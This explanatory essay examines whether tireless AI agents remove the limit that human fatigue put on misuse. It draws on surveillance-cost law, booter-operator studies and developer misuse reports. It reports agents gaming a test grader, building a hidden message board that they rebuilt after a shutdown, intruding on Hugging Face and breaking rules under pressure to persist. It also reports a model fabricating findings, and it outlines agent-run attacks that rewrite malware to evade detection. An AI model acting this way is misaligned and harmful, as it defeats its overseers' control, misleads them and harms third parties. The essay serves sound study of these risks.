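# Tireless AI and the misuse that human fatigue used to limit

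## Tiredness as an unwritten limit on wrongdoing

People who set out to do harm get tired, bored and discouraged, and some of them stop for that reason. The fatigue limit is the cap this puts on how long a person keeps at a harmful task. For example, someone trying to get into a former partner's email account might guess passwords, try the recovery questions and write a fake message from the email company. If nothing has worked by the end of the evening, they may well go to bed and never try again. Software can keep going past that point. In January 2026 Michael Truell, the chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, announced that a swarm of AI agents had spent a week building a web browser without any human stepping in. Truell said the result "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

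An AI model is a program fitted to enormous amounts of text and other data so that it can write, answer questions and produce computer code. An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal, using the result of each step in the next and tools such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Early chatbots could stay on a task for a few seconds, and Goldman describes that span growing to minutes and then hours before the week-long run. How long an agent can keep working depends mostly on money. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text (often a word or part of one), and providers usually charge by the token. Rudenko, the chief technology officer of the software firm MadAppGang, described one agent session that had run for 4 days and 17 hours and had cost $172.16, or about $1.50 an hour.

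### Limits that nobody designed

The idea that effort can restrain conduct as a law does comes from writing on privacy. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) starts from four things that regulate behaviour: laws, markets, social norms, and structure, meaning the physical and technical state of the world. All four work by making some conduct more burdensome. Some structural constraints are explicit, meaning that somebody put them in place to restrain conduct, like a fence around a field or the encryption on a file. A latent structural constraint is a practical barrier, such as expense or effort, that restrains conduct though nobody designed it to.

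One of Surden's examples is court records. A single case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents, some of which contain social security numbers and financial details. These documents were public, but while they existed only on paper, anyone looking for a stranger's details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for one large file after another, and read thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did this on a large scale. Once searchable court documents appeared on public websites, the effort required no longer protected those details.

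No legislature had voted to remove the constraint. Surden calls such a change a rights-shift and compares its effect to the repeal of a privacy law, except that the cause is a new technology and there is no public moment at which people notice what they have lost. Lawmakers tend to overlook latent constraints because the constraints work. While paper records keep snoops out, nobody has a reason to write a rule against snooping. The missing rule can later be mistaken for a decision to allow the conduct.

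Surden suggests that policymakers ask which barrier a new technology lowers, which unwanted conduct that barrier limited, and what else could limit that conduct without hindering good uses. The last question matters because latent constraints hinder good uses too. Paper files, for example, presumably slowed historians as much as identity thieves. Surden therefore advises restricting only the conduct that people know to be harmful, rather than recreating the whole barrier.

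Tiredness fits this theory imperfectly. Surden was writing about the difficulty of searching records, and he treats structural constraints as so strong that the conduct barely happens while they are in place. Fatigue is a weaker constraint, since some stalkers are patient and some fraudsters have worked long hours for years. So where many persistent people were already doing a harm, removing the limit of fatigue should change less than the move from paper files to searchable ones did.

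### What it cost to follow a car

The cost of surveillance can limit its use even when no law does, and *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that cost. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, a US Supreme Court case about police who had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine Justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches, but disagreed about why. Writing for four of them, Alito (2012) said that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so only an unusually important investigation could have justified it.

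Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani estimated them. They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, based on roughly $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and 2,600 working hours. Covert pursuit takes about five agents, placed so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns, and their five cars add $25 an hour in running costs. A radio beeper, an older kind of tracker, cuts the team to two agents in one car. A GPS device needs agents only to install and remove it, which takes four agent-hours ($200), and the service fee is about $40 a month.

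| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit on foot, five agents | $250 | $168,000 |
| Beeper, two agents in one car | $105–113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36–10 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04–5.21 | $30–2,800 |

(The hourly figures for the beeper and the GPS device fall as an operation gets longer, because the fitting costs spread over more hours. Phone companies charged different fees. The estimates leave out the price of equipment and the work of reading the data afterwards.)

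Bankston and Soltani use these numbers to propose a rule of thumb for courts. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should apply. They compare each technique with the generation before it. Over 28 days, pursuit in five cars costs about 2.6 times as much as pursuit with a beeper, so the beeper does not meet the threshold for a violation. Pursuit with a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS tracking, so under this rule the Fourth Amendment should apply to GPS.

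That matches the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to allow beeper tracking on public roads. The match gives only limited support for the number ten, because on their figures any line between about threefold and elevenfold would sort the beeper and the GPS device the same way. They call their choice "admittedly somewhat arbitrary". The figures do establish the size of the drop, which is so large that errors in the assumptions hardly matter.

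The US Supreme Court still considers how much effort surveillance used to take, but it does not use a multiplier. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned police who had asked Google which phones were near a credit union around the time of a robbery. The majority repeated a remark by Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, that long pursuit used to be "difficult and costly". It contrasted this with the "tireless and absolute surveillance" that stored location data allows, and held that obtaining even two hours of such data is a search. It also rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion has gone far enough. That point concerned how much data the police take, so it does not refute a test that sorts techniques by cost, but it suggests that the Court is reluctant to adopt numerical thresholds.

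### Tiredness and the limits next to it

Tiredness explains little of the saving in the hourly costs, which is nearly all wages. An agent costs $50 an hour in both the first and the tenth hour of a shift. The five-person team exists mainly to cover the possible routes, although it also lets agents change shifts or take a break. Alito did allude to endurance when he joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent of a GPS tracker would be a very small constable hiding in the suspect's coach, with "incredible fortitude and patience".

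Fatigue shows up more clearly in another of Bankston and Soltani's calculations. After the 2012 ruling, the FBI said it had to get warrants for, or switch off, 3,000 GPS devices. Following 3,000 people the old way would take 15,000 agents. The Bureau had 13,785, so it would have fallen 1,215 short even if every agent had worked around the clock. Because people need rest, filling those 15,000 posts day and night would take more than three times as many agents, about 50,500 if each worked 2,600 hours a year.

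A large organisation with money can overcome fatigue by paying for more shifts. Someone acting alone usually cannot. A potential accomplice may refuse, may want a share of the proceeds, and may tell others. Fatigue therefore probably limits individuals and small groups most, in projects that bring in little or no money, such as harassing an ex or pestering a public office. It should matter much less to a state intelligence service or a well-funded fraud gang.

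The cost of labor is the easiest limit to confuse with fatigue, because AI reduces both. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, have tended to use the same generic attack on everyone. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes tailoring an attack to each victim as having been prohibitively costly, and argues that agents able to read a victim's documents and images could change that. This may well be right, but the obstacle it describes is the cost of paying someone to read the documents, not the reader's tiredness.

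Lack of skill also stops people, even when they are well rested, and a model that writes the missing code removes that obstacle without any long effort. Repetition can strengthen the fear of being caught, since each further attempt may leave another trace. Sotomayor (2012), in a separate opinion in the GPS case, quoted an earlier ruling's two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility". A cheap, secret tracker gets around both, but the first depends on budgets and the second on people finding out. Conscience makes some people stop because they come to see the act as wrong.

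A rough way to distinguish tiredness from other limits on wrongdoing is to ask what would get the person going again. Sleep or a change of shift cures tiredness, but it doesn't help somebody who cannot write the code or who fears arrest. Boredom is harder to identify, because a rested person can still find the work too dull to resume, and from the outside this may look like a change of heart. Discouragement is partly mood and partly a reasonable inference, after fifty failures, that the task can't be done. An AI agent avoids the mood, but the task may still be impossible. Together, these limits set an actor's attempt budget, the number of tries they can make before they stop or someone stops them.

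### The argument

Applied to AI, Surden's idea gives an argument in four steps:

1. Tedium holds some harms down.
2. AI agents do the tedious part without tiring.
3. No other limit holds those harms at the old level.
4. So those harms will grow unless someone builds a limit.

The conclusion applies only to harms for which the first three claims are all true: the harm was tedious, agents now carry it out, and nothing else restrains it. It is fairly easy to find harms that meet one of these conditions, but harder to find one that meets all three.

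People most readily accept, and least often check, the claim that tedium limits wrongdoing. Research on bored cybercriminals provides some direct evidence for it, but police surveillance can support it only by analogy, because the cost of paying officers was most of what had limited tracking. Cheap tracking did spread, and in a survey that Bankston and Soltani cite, 83% of more than seventy police agencies used GPS to track suspects.

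In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) argues that a human attacker has limited time and attention, while an agent loses little by abandoning a failed attempt and can keep going. The number in the title comes from an intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed around 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night. Most of the weaknesses behind the recent incidents that Lorica discusses were ordinary, such as accounts with too much access, and Lorica concludes that the change was in persistence.

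Persistence here means continuing and adapting after failure. It is different from speed, skill or numbers, but a count of actions can't separate them. Agents can run several approaches at once, which is an advantage of numbers. Lorica also cites a company intrusion in which work that would have taken human operators about two weeks took less than ten hours, which is mainly a gain in speed. A person working at human pace could not have done either, even without getting tired.

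People also remain involved. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". Supervising agents can be dull too, so the hackers may still feel some fatigue.

Developers make agents persistent through training and instructions because persistence helps on long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested a set-up that pushed agents to keep working on tasks they could not complete without breaking a rule. Across three models, the rate of violations rose from 38.9% to 68.8%. When a user asked questions, the rate fell back to its level without the push. An agent's tirelessness is therefore partly a setting that somebody could turn down. Persistence alone is also a poor measure of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a long-running process may remain tightly constrained,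 while one brief action can have lasting consequences.

The argument looks weakest in claiming that no other limit will hold. Police, bank checks and the fear of prison remain, and AI adds a new barrier in its safeguards, the training or filtering meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, these attacks had become less successful over time, but sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If that pattern holds for newer models, safeguards are weakest against the repeated attempts that tiredness used to limit.

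Safeguards matter least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider seeing how they use them. The same assessment put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the assessment's 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

People have built limits to replace lost ones before. When copying became easy, publishers added technical locks to digital works, and Surden reads this as an attempt to rebuild a lost latent constraint. When tracking became easy, judges required warrants, and the FBI had to comply or switch its devices off. Such rules are easier to impose on the police, who want their evidence to stand up in court, than on a stalker who is already breaking the law. A limit on the stalker probably has to come from the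 company that runs the model, or from the website, bank or office that receives the attempts.

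## Whether boredom really limits crime, and whether AI has changed that

The best direct evidence that tedium limits wrongdoing comes from people who run booters, which are websites that, for a small fee, knock a victim offline by sending more traffic than the victim's connection can handle. Many customers are gamers who want to disconnect an opponent. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters and a search of more than 70 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss and trade such services.

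### Why booter operators quit

Running a booter is mostly maintenance. An operator has to rent servers, configure them, and find a new hosting company whenever the old one bans the site. Many attacks bounce traffic off misconfigured machines, so somebody has to keep scanning for those machines and filtering the results. Customers want help when a payment fails or they cannot work out how to launch an attack. One former operator described sitting at a screen to scan, filter and filter again, and told the researchers that after almost a year, "I lost all motivation, and really didn't care anymore". Someone who had controlled a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) wrote on a chat channel that they "got bored n deleted it".

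The dullness did not put people off at once. One interviewee liked the work because it ran on "autopilot" and left time to smoke weed. Boredom built up later, once operators saw that the job would bring them little more money or status. They were learning few new skills, and other hackers did not respect them for the work. They left partly because they were bored and partly because they sensibly judged that their prospects were poor. An AI agent could take over the scanning, but it would not improve the operator's reputation.

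Bored operators can also move on to worse crimes instead of quitting. Collier and colleagues cite Marcus Hutchins, who grew bored with running botnets and a hosting service for "whiny customers" and turned to writing malicious software, which he enjoyed far more. They consider him an exception because few operators have the skill to make that move.

Eleven interviews can show that some operators quit out of boredom, but not what share of them do. The researchers recruited through the booters' own websites and chat channels, so they may have missed operators who prefer to keep quiet. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, they acknowledge that they "set out to look for" boring work and were not surprised to find it. The method described in the paper is a little more reassuring, because the interviewers began with general questions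 about how operators spent their time, and the answers pointed them towards upkeep. In a post about the 2021 journal version, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers made a stronger claim, that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the justice system. This is plausible because police have little time for petty offenders, but interviews and forum posts are a poor way to count the people who leave.

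### Making the work duller

If boredom drives operators out, police and hosting companies could try to increase it. This would be a version of situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender's character. The chart *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sorts such measures into five groups. The first, "Increase the Effort", includes steering locks, electronic access cards, street closures and limits on selling spray paint to juveniles.

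Unlike a steering lock, which adds the same obstacle for every thief, a takedown can make work for the same offender repeatedly. In a takedown, a hosting company removes an illegal site. Critics call this whack-a-mole because the site soon reappears somewhere else. Collier and colleagues think it may work anyway, since each takedown forces an already bored administrator to set the site up again. They ask "how boring and laborious can we make this work before people quit?" The tedium of running a booter began as an unintended constraint built into the work, and repeated takedowns would make it partly deliberate.

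They prefer this to relying on arrests, because arrests can make the work look exciting and give its community a shared enemy. Booters also depend on one another. Smaller services resell the capacity of larger ones, and one operator said 70% of their attack power came from other sites. A few resignations at the larger services could therefore disrupt many others.

A resignation may not reduce crime, because somebody else could take over. Collier and colleagues note that when a leader is arrested, lieutenants and competitors are usually ready to step in. But they also report a shortage of competent people willing to manage a booter's servers, so the person with the dull job may be harder to replace than the person in charge.

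Research on offline crime gives some reason to think that offenders don't simply go elsewhere. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime-prevention measures. They found signs that crime had moved in 26% of the tests that looked for it. In 27%, they found signs that the benefit had spread to places or targets the measure did not cover. Where crime moved, the increase elsewhere cancelled only part of the reduction.

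These findings may not carry over well to the internet. Most of the research concerns crime moving to nearby streets over a short period. Little of it moves, and one explanation is that burglars know only a few neighbourhoods, and exploring a new one takes effort and brings unfamiliar risks. A booter operator can find a new hosting company from home. Researchers also know much less about offenders who keep the same target but change their method, such as by taking up AI.

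### What AI has changed on the forums

Much of a booter operator's work is repetitive enough for ordinary software to do, but Collier and colleagues explain that operators mostly hadn't automated it because they lacked the technical skill. The work therefore stayed tedious partly because of this lack of skill, which AI seems able to make up for. Someone who could never have written a script to manage servers can now ask an agent to manage them.

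To find out whether people were doing this, Hughes, Collier and Thomas went back to the same archive for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). The archive then held more than 100 million posts. They used keywords to select 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added data up to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

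They found much talk about AI but little disruption. Novices gained little, because ready-made attack scripts were already available and AI-written code still needed someone who could spot its mistakes. Experienced users saved some time, mostly on ordinary programming. Adoption was clearest in schemes that were already heavily automated and earned little per attempt. These included social media bots, some romance scams, and search-engine fraud, in which people mass-produce web pages to climb the search rankings and collect advertising money.

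Even these schemes involved a lot of manual work. One guide to selling AI-written e-books told readers to generate the text chapter by chapter, assemble it in a document editor, correct it and then "humanise" it. People running bots had to introduce automated posts slowly, with random delays, so that platforms wouldn't notice and ban them.

Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents for running booters, administering botnets or cashing out the proceeds. In 2026 they found some, and the agents mostly seemed to be automating "boring" administration and maintenance and the running of bots. This is the most relevant finding for the argument about fatigue, because similar work had worn out the booter operators. It is an early sign at best, since nobody has measured whether operators with agents stay in business longer.

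The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so the study offers little evidence about private groups or professional gangs. Hughes and colleagues argue that if agents were making a big difference, somebody on the forums would be selling tools or guides for them. That is a reasonable test for most criminal techniques, but it seems weaker for agents. Hughes and colleagues themselves report that when forum users asked for bots that could browse online shops in a human-like way, others told them to use the mainstream AI companies' agents. Sellers have little reason to build a black market around something that an ordinary subscription provides. An operator who would have quit after a year but carries on for a second with an agent's help also has no particular reason to post about it.

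AI companies' safeguards have created some new tedium. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a few days or a week. Older jailbreaks kept working on open-weight models, but users found those models slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues compare the safeguards to takedowns, arguing that neither stops a determined person but both add enough cost and annoyance to make operating at scale harder.

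### Operations in which AI did much of the work

AI developers' own investigations are more alarming. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand payment to keep it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and wrote ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. When its first attempts to hide malicious software from security products failed, it supplied new ones. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) later described the humans in this case as "very much still in the loop".

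The espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, required much less work from its operators. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people contributing 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person accounted for at most a seventh of the total time.

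Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists three of them alongside the two earlier ones.

| Operation | Reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organisations in a month | One person directed the work throughout |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful of them breached | 10–20% of the effort: chose targets and approved major steps |
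| Russian espionage, disclosed September 2026 | More than 20 organisations targeted | Mainly refined the agents' instructions |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, disclosed September 2026 | About 50 organisations targeted | Built the system, used its output and took part in some intrusions |
| Theft through a software provider, disclosed September 2026 | Data of about 200 client organisations | Very little: agents did nearly all the work |

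The Russian case is the most relevant to tedium. When a security product starts detecting a piece of malicious software, the attacker has to alter it and try again, and defenders have long relied on this to slow attackers down. The Russian group's agents monitored whether security products were detecting its software and, if so, rewrote it until none did. This removes the advantage that Collier and colleagues saw in takedowns, because the repeated work no longer falls on someone who might get sick of it. In the Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, agents kept looking for software flaws and collecting documents while the people running them were away.

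These groups gained more than persistence. At its peak, the 2025 espionage campaign made several requests per second, and its agents worked on many targets at once, which probably explains much of its reach. Fatigue should matter more to someone acting alone, like the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic reports that this person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. The attacks lasted a month and ran on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. Someone that motivated might have kept going without AI, though probably against fewer targets.

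AI also left people some dull work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Persistence did not guarantee success either. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

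These cases are consistent with the forum study because the two cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary participants in open forums, while Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse". The company can see only how people use its own models. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and they cite a rebuttal that pointed to the high failure rate of the operation disclosed in November 2025. A fair reading is that agents can now do most of the tedious work in a serious attack, but that in mid-2026 most petty cybercriminals were not yet using them this way.

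The skill that attackers need may also be changing. After analysing 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate the AI's work, which it calls orchestration, rather than in technical skill. By that measure, many of the booter operators would be low-risk, at least until orchestration becomes easy too.

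### Labour or exposure

Whether tireless agents lead to more attacks depends on what limits the number of attacks today. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the yearly harm from each. Their models use four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

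Tirelessness acts mainly on the second factor. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one of the models, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. Some of this difference is expected, because a probability cannot exceed 1 while the number of attempts has no upper limit. They also disagreed more about AI that could solve harder tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

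Two experts could reasonably give very different estimates of the number of attempted attacks, depending on what they think holds attackers back. If attackers are limited by labour, an agent that does the work should raise the number a lot, but if they are limited by the risk of detection, it may only get them caught sooner.

Suppose that each attempt carries a 2% chance of detection, independent of the others, and that detection ends the campaign. The chance of detection within n attempts is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Someone who gets bored after 10 attempts has an 18% chance of being caught. An agent willing to make 200 attempts has a 98% chance, and on average it would be detected at about the fiftieth. The agent would therefore make several times as many attempts as the person on average, but far fewer than twenty times as many.

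The disclosed operations offer some support for both views. Anthropic says the 2025 espionage campaign was eventually detected because the attack was sustained, as one would expect if exposure is the limit. But agents can lower the risk of each attempt. The Russian group's agents rewrote software that security products had recognised, and the hacktivist's stolen keys made malicious requests look like those of the keys' owners. If such methods cut the risk per attempt in the example from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of detection within 200 attempts falls from 98% to 63%.

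Detection also does not always end a campaign. A banned user may open another account, just as a booter may return after a takedown. Labour probably limits booter operators more than exposure does, if burnout really removes more of them than the police do. Exposure is more likely to be the main limit on a group that breaks into government networks, because its staff can share the work and skilled defenders are looking for the group.

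## What it means for a machine not to tire

Persistence means continuing and adapting after failure. It is easy to confuse with speed, skill and numbers, because all of them can make an attacker succeed more often. One way to isolate it is to imagine a single copy of an agent that is no faster or more skilled than the person it replaces. If the agent finishes a task that the person would have abandoned, the difference is due to persistence.

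### A script, a troll farm and a fanatic

A spam script that sends one message to a million addresses never tires. If mail filters start blocking the message after the first hundred thousand, the script sends the other nine hundred thousand anyway. It continues without adapting, so it isn't persistent in this sense. Such scripts have existed for decades without removing the fatigue limit, because a person still had to notice the blocking and write a new message. The booter operators were in a similar position, since their software didn't do the upkeep for them.

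A troll farm is an office that pays people to post online under false names. Every worker gets tired, but the office can post day and night by running shifts, and its managers can change tactics when a platform bans their accounts. It can persist without AI as long as it has a payroll and staff who keep quiet. For a troll farm, AI agents mostly reduce the wage bill.

If agents do remove the limit that fatigue puts on misuse, the effect is probably largest among people with mild motives and no staff. A fanatic, such as a stalker who has pursued the same person for ten years, barely tires because the goal matters so much to them. Agents could give the stalker speed and numbers but not much more persistence. An agent's persistence doesn't depend on how strongly its user feels, so a person whose grudge would have faded within a week could start something that continues for months.

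### 650 failed ideas

In August 2026, Anthropic described a long run by an unreleased version of its Claude model. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was still unproved at the time, says that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on one line. These zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed.

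The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that a lead agent starts to do parts of the work. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and checked one another's arguments. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The best previous figure was 41.6%.

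The 650 failures did not wear the model down. Anthropic reports that the second session went much deeper than the first. Most people would have given up long before the 650th idea, or come back to the problem with less enthusiasm.

But the model did stop, and a person had to restart it. Sumner also kept sending messages during the second session, mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped to overcome the model's initial scepticism, which may have come from training on text about how hard open problems are. The model seems to have avoided feeling discouraged, but it still concluded, too pessimistically, that the task couldn't be done. Anthropic does not report a comparison run without the encouragement, so it's hard to say how much the messages mattered. The 60 subagents may have mattered more, and they are an advantage of numbers rather than of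 tirelessness.

The prompting required very little of Sumner. Typing "keep going" takes no knowledge of number theory, and a program can do it just as well. According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, a person can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file. So the need for encouragement would hold a wrongdoer back only until they had automated the prompts.

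The AI security company Irregular warns that agents may treat ordinary motivational instructions, such as "this task is urgent and must be completed", as permission to hack their way past an obstacle.

### Agents that resumed after a shutdown

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* attributes the zeta-function result and two unwelcome events to the same trait. In one, an assistant removed a stranger from a gym waiting list. The other was the intrusion at Hugging Face that Lorica wrote about. The agents in that intrusion belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could break into software and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

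The agents were supposed to work separately, but from May 2026 agents in training left notes for one another on an internal service, and these grew into a shared message board. In early July, heavy activity by agents crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and finished its first repairs on 6 July. This also wiped the board. The people leading the response did not yet understand the board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new board by a different route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes the coordination after the shutdown as more aggressive than before it.

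The dates suggest that the agents that rebuilt the board were probably new ones rather than the group that lost it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the attack to test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. The old notes were gone, but these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and they faced the same kind of task. In this respect they resembled a troll farm more than a fanatic, because stopping individual agents achieved little while OpenAI kept starting others with the same habits.

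OpenAI found that individual agents were persistent too, and rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI gave them more tokens for reasoning. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means but kept trying tended to drift towards forbidden ones. Their persistence came partly from training. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

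According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answers the test asked for, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the grader would check how they got the answers. In many cases they worked on the intrusion for days longer without improving their scores. A tired person might well have submitted the answers and stopped.

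The number of agents mattered as well as their persistence. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It judged that together they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Activity against Hugging Face dropped after a large batch of runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. By then, the attack had produced little that helped with the test.

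Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. It now plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. That would give models a reason to quit, but only if their developers choose to train them this way.

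### What a larger token budget buys

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Researchers usually count it in tokens. The same number of tokens can go to one long attempt, in which the agent has room to notice mistakes and change course, or to several shorter attempts in parallel. The long attempt is close to persistence as defined here, while the parallel attempts are closer to having more copies. Experiments that lengthen a single attempt therefore give a rough measure of how much an agent gains by not stopping.

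The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run such experiments on hacking exercises. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In simplified form:

success with budget T ≈ success with budget T₀ + g × log₂(T ÷ T₀)

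Here g is the gain in success rate per doubling of tokens. AISI says a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so g would be roughly 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 points after that another 100 million. Persistence keeps raising the success rate in this range, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

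Models' ability to benefit from larger token budgets is fairly new. AISI says that before November 2025 a larger budget rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimates that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, have an 80% chance of finishing a hacking task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. Given 50 million tokens, they have the same chance of finishing a task that would take about 14 hours. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

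The gains depend heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the compute budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones. The larger budgets added 11.7 percentage points on a set of advanced mathematics problems and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They added only 0.3 points on a medical test, and 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software-engineering tests, although the usual budgets for those two were already large.

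McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same, which in effect screened out behaviour like the spam script's. Resubmitting raised scores on all five tests by 6.4 to 17.3 points, but 90% of the improvement came within the first 3 to 14 submissions, depending on the test. If each attempt had the same small, independent chance of success, scores would have kept rising for longer, so a model that had failed a dozen times on these problems was usually stuck.

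On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 when they didn't. AISI likewise says that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. The evidence that persistence helps is therefore stronger for hacking than for persuasion. An agent trying passwords on an account learns whether each one works, while an agent trying to win a stranger's trust may wait days for an ambiguous reply.

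### What an attempt costs

Whoever runs an agent that never tires still has to pay for its tokens. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of some fairly ordinary misuse. They gave harmful tasks, such as posting abuse or scam advertisements, to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. They carried out 50 of the tasks by hand for comparison.

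| Who did the task | Cost per task | Seconds per task | Completed out of 50 on a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.215 | 320 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.211 | 229 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.121 | 204 | 3 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | $0.038 | 272 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | $0.014 | 508 | not tested |
| AutoGLM-Phone, run locally | negligible | 89 | 48 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, run locally | negligible | 58 | 39 |
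| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, run locally | negligible | 44 | not tested |
| A person | – | 78 | – |

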